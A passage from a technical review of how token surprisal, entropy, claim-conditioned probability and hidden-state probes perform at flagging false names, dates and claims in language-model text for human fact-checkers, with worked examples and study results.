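The word the model wrote counts as agreeing. The calculation leaves out alternatives that neither agree nor contradict, because they would have begun a different claim. Adding up the probabilities of the agreeing words keeps a word from seeming surprising only because the model could have used a synonym.

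The table applies this to the Ghent sentence, again with invented probabilities. The last column shows the negative base-2 logarithm of CCP, which is on the same scale as surprisal. For the year, the unrelated probability of 0.10 covers words like "December", which start a different detail.

| Word | Surprisal | Agreeing | Contradicting | Unrelated | CCP in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| signed | 3 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
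| Ghent | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 1814 (true) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 1815 (false) | 1.74 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.58 |

An overseer who marks everything above 1 bit now catches only the false year, which was impossible with any threshold on plain surprisal.

But CCP measures the model's uncertainty about a claim, not whether the claim is false. If the rival cities had a total probability of 0.50 instead of 0.10, the correct "Ghent" would score 1.58 bits, the same as the false year. A popular misconception that the model has learned would still score close to zero.

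The method also needs the model's most probable alternatives at each position. Fadeeva and colleagues used the top ten and found no further gain beyond about eight, but OpenAI's interface gave them only five, and several newer commercial models return none. A separate program has to split the text into claims and match each claim to the words it came from, which failed for about 5 percent of the claims from one model. The NLI model added only 3 to 8 percent to the running time.

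The result then depends on how the NLI model sorts the alternatives. Its input ends at the word in question, so it compares "The treaty was ratified" with "The treaty was signed". Countries normally sign a treaty before they ratify it, so the NLI model might well count "ratified" as agreeing with "signed", even though "ratified in Ghent in 1814" would be false.

Function words are another weak point. Fadeeva and colleagues give every word on a standard list of common words a CCP of 1, or zero bits. That removes many false alarms, but the list includes "not", "before" and "after". Britain and the United States signed the Treaty of Ghent two weeks before the Battle of New Orleans. If a model wrote that they signed it after the battle, the false word "after" would score zero bits, the lowest possible score.

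Even so, CCP detected false claims better than plain probability did in nearly all of Fadeeva and colleagues' tests. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) includes CCP in the family of methods that researchers usually use as baselines.

### Words made of several tokens

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can split a single word into several. *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (Nair and Resnik, 2023) gives the example of "decomposition", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into "dec", "om" and "position". Most researchers calculate a word's surprisal by adding up the surprisals of its tokens, which is equivalent to multiplying the tokens' probabilities.

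That gives the right answer if the tokens mark where each word ends, but in many popular models, including the GPT and Llama families, they mark only where a word begins. Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) use the name "John" as an example in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*. The token for "John" may be the whole name or the start of "Johnson" or "Johnathan". Its probability covers all of these, so it overstates the probability of the word "John" and makes the name look less surprising than it is. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the probabilities of all possible words, computed this way, can add up to more than 1.

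Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction. Write $B$ for the event that the next token begins a new word or that the text ends. Then

$$p(w \mid c) = p(\text{tokens of } w \mid c) \times \frac{p(B \mid c, w)}{p(B \mid c)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word ends where it appears to end. The denominator is the probability that the previous word had already ended. Suppose the token "John" has a probability of 0.20 after "signed by", and that a new word follows it 60 percent of the time. If the denominator is close to 1, the word "John" has a probability of 0.12 and a surprisal of 3.1 bits, compared with 2.3 bits for the token alone.

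The correction can reverse which of two words is more surprising. Without it, if a tokenizer builds "matron" from "mat" and "ron", "matron" can never look more probable than "mat", because its probability is that of "mat" multiplied by that of "ron". In a sentence where "matron" was the better fit, a related method by Shi and colleagues gave "mat" 15.4 bits of surprisal and "matron" 13.8.

Over a large body of text, such errors mostly cancel out. Pimentel and Meister found that many studies of reading used uncorrected probabilities, including work by Wilcox and colleagues and by Oh and Schuler. When they repeated one such analysis, the correction improved predictions of reading times slightly but consistently across four datasets and left the conclusions unchanged.

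An overseer checking a single name can't average surprisal over many words, and tokenizers are likely to split names. In the newspaper articles and stories that Nair and Resnik examined, GPT-2's tokenizer split 5 percent of words, or 11 percent when function words were excluded. Split words had much higher surprisal than unsplit ones, but whether they had two, three or four pieces made little difference. Nair and Resnik used simple models based on five-token sequences, so the gap between split and unsplit words may be a different size in modern models. Some of the gap surely reflects rarity, because tokenizers keep common words whole.

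### Tokens that change what comes next

A token that looks trivial can affect what the model goes on to write. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for "forking tokens", where swapping one token for a probable alternative leads to a very different outcome.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer 30 questions from each of seven sets, including maths problems, general knowledge and story writing. At every token of each answer, they substituted each alternative that had a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten of them, and let the model finish the text 30 times for each one. They recorded how often each final answer came up and used a statistical model to find tokens where those frequencies changed abruptly. This took about a million tokens, or two dollars, per answer, so it isn't a practical way to check documents.

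The share of answers with at least one abrupt change ranged from zero, for a simple puzzle about coin flips, to 63 percent, for a task of joining the last letters of four names. It was 43 percent for general-knowledge questions and 7 percent for short stories.

Some forks were at words an overseer would want to check. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Before it named anyone, its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Once it wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967, nearly all the continuations gave the wrong answer.

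Other forks were at punctuation. In a maths problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. The correct answer was 21. Nothing in the parenthesis was necessary to solve the problem, and a fact-checker would have had no reason to check it.

Tokens that lead a model to a wrong answer can also be unsurprising. In a physics problem, GPT-3.5 wrote an acceleration of 9.8 when its own equation gave 8.9, the right answer. The digit "9" had a probability of 54 percent and "8" had 29 percent, so the wrong digit had a surprisal of only 0.9 bits. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three maths problems in which a small Llama model went wrong at a comma, a full stop and the word "The". Each was the model's most probable next token, and each led it to leave out part of the problem,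 such as the host of a birthday party. When the researchers weakened the model's bias toward frequent tokens, it produced a less common word and reached the right answer. These three cases are only illustrations, but in each, flagging high-surprisal tokens would probably have missed the point where the model went wrong.

When models reason step by step, they are often most uncertain at connectives. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model, wrote while solving competition maths problems. Over half the tokens had almost no entropy. Those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose", while word endings and parts of formulas had the lowest. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports the same pattern and also that some low-entropy tokens are overconfident hallucinations.

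Wang, Yu and colleagues argue that the high-entropy tokens are points where the reasoning can branch. They tested this by changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Lowering it for the high-entropy tokens reduced scores much more than lowering it for all the others. This suggests that variety is useful at those positions, but it doesn't show that any particular "however" decides an answer.

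Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. They compiled recurring phrases that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach", and called the tokens in them planning tokens. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others only varied the phrasing. The 10 percent figure probably understates how many high-entropy tokens matter, since the list covers only common phrases and would miss a decisive parenthesis. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) makes a similar criticism, pointing to positions where the options are near-synonyms such as "company" and "company's". It proposes substituting the alternatives and checking whether the outcome changes, much as Bigelow and colleagues did.

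Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty mathematically. They divide the vocabulary into "scaffold" tokens, meaning connectives and formatting, and everything else, which they call content. If $s$ is the total probability of scaffold tokens at a position, its entropy is exactly

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{scaffold}} + (1 - s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

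Here $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of the choice between scaffold and content, and the other two terms are the entropies within each group. Total entropy can be high at a position even when the content that will follow is nearly certain. In one model trained to reason, the scaffold side accounted for 41 percent of the top fifth of positions by entropy.

In the same model, knowing which of those connectives came next still gave an average of 1.16 bits of information about the first content token after it. So connectives aren't trivial, but that much information about one token is far from enough to determine whether the final answer is right.

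Papamichalis and Ruane also tested more directly which tokens a solution needs. They deleted half the tokens from that model's solutions to school maths problems and had it answer from the rest. With the full solutions, it got 75.5 percent right. Keeping the most surprising half gave 20.2 percent, compared with 38.7 percent for a random half. Ranking only the content tokens, by how surprising each was among content tokens, gave 52.0 percent. Much of this accuracy came from copying the answer, which solutions tend to state several times. With those statements of the answer removed, the full solutions gave 41.2 percent, the surprising half 8.3 percent, the random half 12.4 percent and the content ranking 12.0 percent.

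The order varied with the model and the share of tokens kept, and a solution with missing tokens is hard to use whichever ones are kept. But the result is still some evidence against the importance claim, at least for reasoning text. An overseer who highlights such text by surprisal will highlight many connectives. A few of them may mark real changes in the reasoning, but the overseer can't tell from a highlighted "however" which fact to check.

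### Rare but correct names

Whether a claim is true nearly always depends on the names in it, so a correct name with high surprisal is a different kind of false alarm from a surprising verb or connective. How an overseer can handle it depends on what made the name surprising.

Sometimes surprisal is high only because the wording is rare. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that mean the United States and still give "U.S. of A." a tiny probability. Adding up the probabilities of the name's variants fixes this, as Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) does for synonyms.

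Sometimes the model hasn't learned the fact, as with the obscure painter's birthplace. If it produces the right town by chance, that town will be as surprising as any wrong one. Grouping doesn't help, because the other towns contradict the chosen one. An overseer would be right to check the claim, since the alarm can be recognized as false only in hindsight.

A model may also favour common words over a rare name that fits the context better, as *The Direction of Ignorance* suggests. One way to compensate is to reweight the probabilities by inverse document frequency (idf), a number that is larger for tokens that occur in fewer documents. *HalluEntity* (2025) gives the formula, as part of a detection method called Focus:

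$$\hat{p}(w \mid c) = \frac{p(w \mid c)\,\text{idf}(w)}{\sum_v p(v \mid c)\,\text{idf}(v)}$$

Suppose a rare surname has a probability of 0.2 and an idf of 9, while the other 0.8 belongs to common words with an idf of 3. Multiplying each probability by its idf gives 1.8 for the surname and 2.4 for the common words. The surname's adjusted probability is therefore 1.8 divided by 4.2, or about 0.43, and its surprisal falls from 2.3 to 1.2 bits.

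However, the formula gives a false name the same discount as an equally rare correct one. Dividing by the probability after a neutral prompt, as Holtzman and colleagues did, has a similar drawback. If the context raises a surname's probability from one in a million to one in twenty, the name is clearly connected to the subject, but it might belong to a colleague who didn't make the discovery. Both adjustments save the overseer from checking some correct names, but they may also hide false names that are just as rare.

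## How well surprisal picks out false names, dates and places

The error claim is that false names, dates and figures tend to have higher surprisal than true ones. Testing it requires text in which someone has labelled each detail as true or false. Some of the first tests used systems that describe a picture, table or article, because a person can check the output against the input.

### Early tests on captions and summaries

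Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, tested four models that caption photographs. For each model, they judged whether 400 verbs fitted their pictures and grouped the verbs by the model's entropy when it chose them. In the lowest-entropy group, three models made no errors and the fourth got 3 percent of its verbs wrong. In the highest-entropy group, 22 to 44 percent were wrong. The groups can be small (the top figure, 43.75 percent, could be 7 verbs out of 16), but the share of objects mentioned that weren't in the picture also rose with entropy.

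Even at the highest entropies, most of the verbs were right. Xiao and Wang explain that entropy can't track errors exactly because some of it comes from choosing among suitable words. Only the part that comes from giving probability to unsuitable words can lead to an error. Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle. A model that gives "bike" and "bicycle" a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 1 bit and no chance of being wrong. If it gives 0.9 to "bike" and 0.1 to "car", the entropy is only 0.47 bits, but it will be wrong one time in ten.

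They also trained several copies of each model and measured how much the copies disagreed. This disagreement correlated with errors at 0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for the copies' average entropy. Disagreement is a better sign than entropy that the copies haven't learned the answer, because copies that have all learned two synonyms will split their probability between them in the same way.

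In a second test, a model turned Wikipedia tables into sentences. Of the 5 percent of sentences with the lowest average entropy, 99 percent were faithful to the table, compared with 41 percent for the 5 percent with the highest. But fewer than half of the high-entropy sentences were fluent, so a reader would have noticed something wrong with many of them anyway. Current models rarely write sentences with such obvious flaws.

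Summaries are harder to judge because a detail can be missing from the article and still be true. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 entities in 800 news summaries written by BART, an early summarization model. The summaries added 862 entities that the articles didn't support, and 441 of those were true. For example, one article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

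Cao and colleagues estimated each entity's probability twice. One model saw only the rest of the summary, which gives the prior probability, and another also saw the article, which gives the posterior. Seeing the article lowers the entity's surprisal by

$$\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{posterior}}}{p_{\text{prior}}}$$

bits. If a name goes from 0.001 to 0.5, its surprisal falls by 9 bits, presumably because the name is in the article. An invented name might go from 0.02 to 0.03, a fall of only 0.6 bits. "Jean-Claude" before "Juncker" barely changes either, but its probability is high from the start, so it takes both numbers to tell it from an invention.

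A simple classifier that used these two probabilities, and whether the entity appeared in the article, classified 91 percent of entities correctly. Labeling every entity true would have been correct about 85 percent of the time, so the improvement was modest. The method also needs a source document, which a model answering from memory doesn't have.

### HalluEntity and its labels

Yeh and colleagues labelled ChatGPT biographies that have no source document. Their dataset, HalluEntity, contains 18,785 units averaging 1.63 words, and 15 percent of the units are false. The journal version of the study, published in September 2025, has the same figures.

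The units include ordinary words and commas. The model GPT-4o did most of the labelling, following samples that Yeh and colleagues wrote, and the researchers checked its work. They changed few labels, and agreement between the labels before and after their corrections was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The underlying verdicts are less certain. Earlier researchers had checked each statement against the person's Wikipedia page, which leaves out many facts. When GPT-4o disagreed with one of those verdicts, Yeh and colleagues searched the web and corrected the label if necessary, but a true statement that both the earlier researchers and GPT-4o had rejected would still be labeled false. They also counted the 8.3 percent of statements that were irrelevant to the person as false.

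The share of false words varies a great deal by word class and position:

| Words | Share in false units |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36.2% |
| Nouns other than names | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| Prepositions | 11.7% |
| First six words of a sentence | 9% |
| Middle of a sentence | 25% |
| Last six words of a sentence | 36% |

Most of these rates are well above 15 percent because they count words rather than units, and false units are longer on average. The rate for people's names was only 13.4 percent, probably because the prompt already named each biography's subject.

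According to the table, nouns, proper nouns and numbers make up 40 percent of the words, and about a third of them are false. The rate for all words is a little over 20 percent, judging by the separate figures for named entities and everything else. A program that marked every noun and number, without using any probabilities, would therefore find false words at about one and a half times the average rate. Surprisal should do better than that to justify its use in a checking tool.

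### What surprisal achieved on the biographies

Yeh and colleagues ran 17 models over the biographies. They averaged the surprisal of the tokens in each unit, then measured how well the averages separated false units from true ones. They did the same with entropy and with claim-conditioned probability (CCP), the score that discounts synonyms and unrelated alternatives. The results below are for Llama3-8B, with precision and recall at the threshold that gives the best F1.

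| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Units to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.568 | 0.180 | 0.742 | 62% |
| Entropy | 0.571 | 0.166 | 0.860 | 78% |
| CCP | 0.565 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 100% |

All three are close to guessing. The last column follows from the other figures. Write $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $P$ for precision. Among $N$ units, the marks catch $rbN$ false ones. Since these are a fraction $P$ of everything marked, the marks cover $rbN/P$ units, and the share an overseer has to check is

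$$\frac{rb}{P} = \frac{0.742 \times 0.15}{0.180} \approx 0.62$$

An average biography has 120 units, of which 18 are false. An overseer who checked the 74 units marked by surprisal would find 13 of the false ones, compared with 11 if they checked 74 units at random. The 46 unmarked units would contain about 5 errors, or 10 percent, so the overseer couldn't safely skip them. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Yeh and colleagues used the labels to choose the threshold.

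Units marked by surprisal were false 1.2 times as often as the average unit. Marking every noun and number gives a ratio of about 1.5. The second ratio counts words rather than units, so the comparison is rough, but surprisal clearly has no advantage here.

Changing the scoring model made little difference. The AUROC for surprisal ranged from 0.54 to 0.62, and Llama3-70B did no better than Llama3-8B. The highest figure came from phi-2, the smallest of the 17 models at 2.7 billion parameters. With Llama3-8B, two methods that also weigh each word's importance reached 0.67 and 0.78.

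CCP is probably more useful than its overall result suggests. With 16 of the 17 models, the threshold with the best F1 marked every unit, which doesn't help an overseer. With phi-2, the best threshold marked about 16 percent of the units and caught 27 percent of the false ones, with a precision of 0.26. If all the unmarked units had the same score, those figures would give an AUROC of 0.57, and phi-2's measured AUROC was 0.571. CCP may therefore pick out a small group of suspicious units and give nearly all the others the same score. An overseer with time to check only one unit in six could still use such a score, though most of the errors would be in the unchecked units.

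### Why the biographies are a hard test

These are proxy results, since ChatGPT wrote the text and other models scored it. To see how much this matters, Yeh and colleagues had three open models write biographies for *HalluEntity* and compared each model's surprisal on its own text with that of six other models. The correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and they conclude that a proxy is a good substitute. But most tokens in a biography are easy for every model to predict, so models can correlate highly by agreeing on those tokens and still disagree about a false birthplace.

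Counting ordinary words as units should have improved surprisal's results, because "is" and "of" are usually both predictable and true. Something else must have offset that advantage, and averaging over tokens may be part of the reason. Suppose a false town name has four tokens with surprisals of 8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, because the first token nearly determines the others. The average is 2.1 bits, less than the 3 bits of the harmless verb "signed" in the Ghent sentence. Averaging lowers the scores of long names most, and long names are often the false ones.

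How well surprisal picks out errors also depends on where they fall in a sentence. Surprisal tends to be high at the start, where the model could take up almost any topic, and falls as the earlier words narrow the options. But the share of false words rises from 9 percent in the first six words to 36 percent in the last six. Surprisal therefore gives more false alarms early in a sentence and misses more errors late in it.

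A true name can also have high surprisal when other true names would have fitted. One biography says the actress Taral Hicks appeared "in films such as" A Bronx Tale, Just Cause and Belly. All three are correct, but they could come in any order, so each has a fairly low probability when it appears. Biographies often contain other lists, such as awards, former clubs and co-authors, and the same happens there.

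### A model's surprisal on its own names and dates

Obeso and colleagues' test is closer to what an overseer would want, because it uses each model's own surprisal and leaves out ordinary words.

The main long-form test, LongFact, consists of requests for factual information, with an added instruction to include as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible. This gives a model many chances to be wrong. A second set, LongFact++, has ten times as many prompts, including questions about famous people and court cases and requests for cited references. HealthBench supplied medical questions, and TriviaQA supplied trivia questions with short answers.

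For the long answers, Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues treated the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail could count as false. They also told the labelling model to ignore small technicalities and look for things the writer had plainly made up.

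To check the labels, a person searched the web for 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with the program on 84 percent. In a larger check, the researchers had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 known errors. The labelling program caught 729 of these, or 80.6 percent, but also flagged 15.8 percent of the unaltered entities. The researchers suspect real answers are harder to label than these passages, because Wikipedia's facts are easy to look up.

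The uncertainty scores include semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning rather than wording. For each entity in a long answer, the program cuts the text just before it and has the model write ten new continuations. GPT-4.1 then puts two continuations in the same group if each entails the other. If $q_c$ is the share of continuations in group $c$, the score is

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

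Suppose five continuations say that a painter was born "in Lyon", three "in the city of Lyon" and two "in Lille". The first two wordings form one group, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is 0.72 bits. Treating the three wordings as separate answers would give 1.49 bits.

The other two methods are probes, small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token as it makes its predictions. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A LoRA probe does the same but also includes small trained additions to the model itself. Obeso and colleagues trained the probes on about 25,000 labelled answers, whereas surprisal needs no training.

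The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, in that order. An entity's token-level score is that of its highest-scoring token, which avoids the lower scores that averaging gives long names. Obeso and colleagues report perplexity, which ranks entities exactly as surprisal does.

| Score | LongFact AUROC | LongFact recall at 10% false positives | HealthBench AUROC | TriviaQA AUROC |
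|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.76, 0.71 | 36%, 30% | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.90, 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.74, 0.71 | 29%, 30% | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.94, 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72, 0.71 | 27%, 39% | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.91, 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85, 0.87 | 59%, 65% | 0.86, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89, 0.90 | 68%, 72% | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.98 |

Surprisal picks out false entities moderately well in a model's own long answers. On LongFact, a false entity has a higher surprisal than a true one about three times out of four for the smaller model and a little less often for the larger. The figures on LongFact++ were 0.75 and 0.73. On medical text, the rate is closer to two times out of three.

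Surprisal and entropy perform almost equally well in the long answers, partly because Obeso and colleagues generated the text at a temperature of 0.1, which raises every probability to the tenth power before rescaling. In the Ghent example, "1814" had twice the probability of "1815", so at this temperature the model would choose it about a thousand times as often. Nearly every token in such text is the one to which the model gave the highest probability, so most false tokens were more probable than the true alternatives. When the most probable token is chosen, its surprisal mainly reflects how widely the probability was spread, which entropy also measures.

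Semantic entropy takes at least ten extra generations per entity, yet it clearly beats surprisal in only one of the long-form comparisons, recall for the 70B model on LongFact. Names and dates have few synonyms, so grouping answers by meaning removes little variation in wording. Grouping also can't help with lists. If ten continuations name five films that an actress appeared in, they form five groups and the score is high, although every answer is right.

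AUROCs are higher here than on the ChatGPT biographies, which fits the argument that harmless words can be surprising. Once another program has picked out the names and dates, surprising verbs and sentence openings are no longer ranked alongside them. The studies also differ in other ways, including the writing model, the labels and whether the surprisal came from the model that wrote the text, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from any single change. Together, though, they suggest that surprisal is moderately useful for ranking details that something else has found, but poor at finding the details to check.

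### What the overseer's queue looks like

For the smaller Llama model, surprisal flagged 36 percent of the false entities on LongFact at a threshold that also flagged 10 percent of the true ones. These rates nearly match those in the invented example of 100 entities, where an overseer checks about 14 and finds 5 of the 15 errors. The 15 percent error rate is an assumption here, taken from the ChatGPT biographies.

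An overseer who checked 14 entities at random would find 2 errors. Checking the marked entities instead would find more than twice as many errors per check, but 11 percent of the unmarked entities would still be false.

With the linear probe on the 70B model, the overseer would check 18 entities and find about 10 of the 15 errors. More than half of the marked entities would be false, compared with 6 or 7 percent of the unmarked ones.

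In general, if $f$ is the false positive rate, the share of entities in the queue is

$$rb + f(1 - b)$$

When errors are rare, the second term is much larger than the first, as it was for the financial agent's claims. At a base rate of 1 percent, only 3 or 4 of every 103 entities marked by surprisal would be false.

Both Llama models date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Surprisal had lower AUROCs with the larger one in all four factual tests, though the difference on HealthBench was tiny. Two models from different releases aren't enough to establish a trend. But if the pattern continues, surprisal will separate false from true less well as errors become rarer, and both changes lower the share of marked entities that are false.

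### Why short answers give better results

On TriviaQA, surprisal reached 0.90 and 0.81, which on their own would make it look like a good detector. Part of the difference from the other results comes from how Obeso and colleagues chose the questions. They had each model answer every question five times at a temperature of 1, and kept only those it got right all five times or wrong all five times. A question that a model gets right 60 percent of the time has less than a one-in-ten chance of being kept. The filter therefore removes most of the questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so the test mainly compares questions the model answers correctly almost every time with ones it almost always gets wrong.

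They also balanced the remaining questions so that half the answers were wrong. That doesn't affect the AUROC, but an overseer would see much lower precision on a system that is usually right.

A trivia question also specifies which detail the model should give. In a long answer, true words can be surprising just because the model could have mentioned a different detail. With a trivia question, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about which answer is right, which is what an overseer wants to measure.

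Some of the drop on LongFact may also come from wrong labels. An automated judge compared each trivia answer with a known correct one, which is easier than searching the web for every detail in a long answer. Labeling errors pull the measured AUROC of any score toward 0.5 if they are unrelated to that score.

Long answers are also harder for a method that doesn't use token probabilities. Obeso and colleagues showed models sentences from their own answers and asked whether each contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models for this task barely helped.

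### What the probes reveal about the model's knowledge

On LongFact, a linear probe on the 70B model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.87, while surprisal from the same run reached 0.71. The simplest interpretation is that the hidden states contain information about a detail's truth that the token probabilities don't show.

Surprisal can be 5 bits both when the model knows a dozen correct films and lists one, and when it has never encountered a painter and guesses her birthplace. The hidden states may differ between these cases, because they also hold information about the subject. Earlier research that Obeso and colleagues cite found patterns inside models that track whether the model recognizes a person or thing, and that affect whether it answers or declines.

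However, the comparison may make the probes look better than they are. The LoRA probes reached AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.90, which is higher than a perfect detector would score if the labels had the error rates from the Wikipedia audit and the mistakes were otherwise random. With those labels, a detector that gave every false entity a score of 1 and every true one a score of 0 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.72 at a base rate of 15 percent. It couldn't exceed about 0.82 at any base rate, because it would disagree with every wrong label.

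Either the labelling program makes fewer mistakes on real answers than on the rephrased Wikipedia passages, or the probes have learned some of its habits, such as rejecting obscure details it couldn't confirm. Obeso and colleagues expect real answers to be harder to label, which favours the second explanation. Surprisal is calculated without the labels, so training on them can't have introduced these habits.

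The probes also did well on maths problems, which weren't in the training data and have known answers, so the test didn't need the labelling program. The linear probe reached 0.85 and 0.86 for the two models, compared with 0.71 and 0.78 for surprisal, so the labelling program doesn't explain all of its advantage. Semantic entropy matched the linear probe on the smaller model. In these tests, every method had to judge a whole solution rather than locate the error in it.

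LoRA probes also work on text from other models. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe to score another model's answers, the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. In these cases, the probe can't be relying only on the writing model's internal uncertainty. It may draw on what the reading model has learned about the subject, or on the kinds of detail that models often invent. Either could help the probe detect an error even if the writing model had no internal sign of it, so these results don't establish that the writing model "knew" it was wrong.

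Probes require access to a model's hidden states, which companies don't normally provide through an API, and someone has to pay for the labels used to train them. Those labels also need to come from long answers, because probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long text.

Even then, the probes flag many correct answers. In one experiment, Llama-3.3-70B stopped and declined to answer a short factual question whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. It attempted only 19 percent of the questions instead of 76, and the share of attempts that were correct rose from 28 to 50 percent. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 55 to 9 or 10, but correct ones also fell, from about 21 to 10. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

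### False relations between real things

Both studies assume that an error can be located in particular words, but when a claim wrongly connects real things, it often can't be. For example, one of the longer spans in Obeso and colleagues' data is "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". If the person was never elected, the claim is false even though no part of the phrase is false by itself.

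Such an error has no natural token at which to show up in surprisal. The surprisal of a phrase is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, and a false relation adds to the surprisal of whichever token first commits the model to it. That token might be "elected", where the model could equally have written "appointed" or "born", and a highlight there looks like any other highlight on a verb. After "elected to the National Academy of", the word "Sciences" is almost certain whether the claim is true or not.

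When no similar statement showed which detail in a sentence was wrong, Yeh and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to apply the verdict to the sentence's most informative words. This can label a real organization as false, and a score that gives the organization a low surprisal is then counted as missing an error.

Obeso and colleagues' program marked whole phrases, which may slightly favour surprisal because each span gets the score of its most surprising token. Half of the spans had at most 5 tokens, but a tenth had 13 or more, and the long ones often contained relational errors. The highest of 13 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 5, so if false spans are longer than true ones, they will score higher even when their individual tokens are no more surprising.

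Relational errors also affect how an overseer should check a marked name. Suppose surprisal highlights "Henry Jackson" in a sentence that blames him for the Senate's failure to ratify a treaty. An overseer who looks up only the name will find a real senator and may approve the sentence. To catch the error, they would have to find out why the Senate didn't ratify the treaty, which takes longer than confirming a name.

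## Combining and reweighting surprisal over words and spans

A false name or phrase usually consists of several tokens, each with its own surprisal, and software that highlights it has to combine those numbers into a single score. It can average them, take the highest, or weight some tokens more than others. The best choice depends partly on where in a false passage the surprisal is high.

### The start of a false passage

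Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied this with RAGTruth, a public collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of data records that language models wrote from source documents. Human annotators had marked the passages that the documents contradict or don't support. For responses from four open models (Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2), Snel and Oh recovered the probabilities each model gave to its own tokens. Each model had between 1,395 and 1,953 marked passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

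They grouped the false tokens by position in the passage and compared each group with all tokens outside the marked passages. For the first false token, surprisal and entropy both reached an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every score they tried had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5.

This is probably because the first false words make the next ones predictable. Once a model has written "Ramos" as the start of someone's birthplace, "Mejia" is one of the few words that can follow, so its surprisal is low even if the person was born somewhere else. Snel and Oh call the later tokens "conditional" because the model generates them based on the false ones before them. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it follows from how surprisal works.

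Errors can build on earlier errors in the same way over longer stretches of text. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, once GPT-3.5 had written "Mia", nearly every continuation led to a wrong answer. In one biography, Yeh and colleagues labelled as false a phrase connecting a footballer with a "Ukrainian club". After that phrase, the name of a well-known Ukrainian club is easy to guess, and "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" had low surprisal. An overseer who finds an error should therefore check any later claims that build on it, even if they are not marked.

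An AUROC of 0.8 would still give an overseer many false alarms. In a response with 200 true tokens, about 40 would on average be more surprising than the first false one. The true tokens in this comparison also include function words and the later parts of names, which are easy to predict. True names and dates tend to start with a surprising token too, so some of the 0.8 probably reflects higher surprisal on important words in general rather than on errors. Snel and Oh looked at true tokens at matching positions in a response, but not at the first tokens of true phrases.

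When Snel and Oh calculated the AUROC within single responses, the average was similar, but the AUROC for the first false token varied widely between responses. The marks would therefore lead an overseer to the start of the error in some responses but miss it in others.

### Averages, maximums and pairs of words

Averaging surprisal over a whole answer lets many predictable words hide one doubtful phrase. Taking the maximum avoids this but lets a single rare name or unusual synonym determine the score. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the least confident pair of neighbouring words as a compromise.

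The program first joins tokens into words, splitting the text only at spaces. A word's confidence is the average probability of its tokens. The program then averages the confidence of every word with that of the next word, finds the pair with the lowest average, and takes the negative logarithm. If word $k$ has the tokens $G_k$, with probabilities $p_i$, then

$$q_k = \frac{1}{|G_k|} \sum_{i \in G_k} p_i, \qquad \text{score} = -\ln \left( \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2} \right)$$

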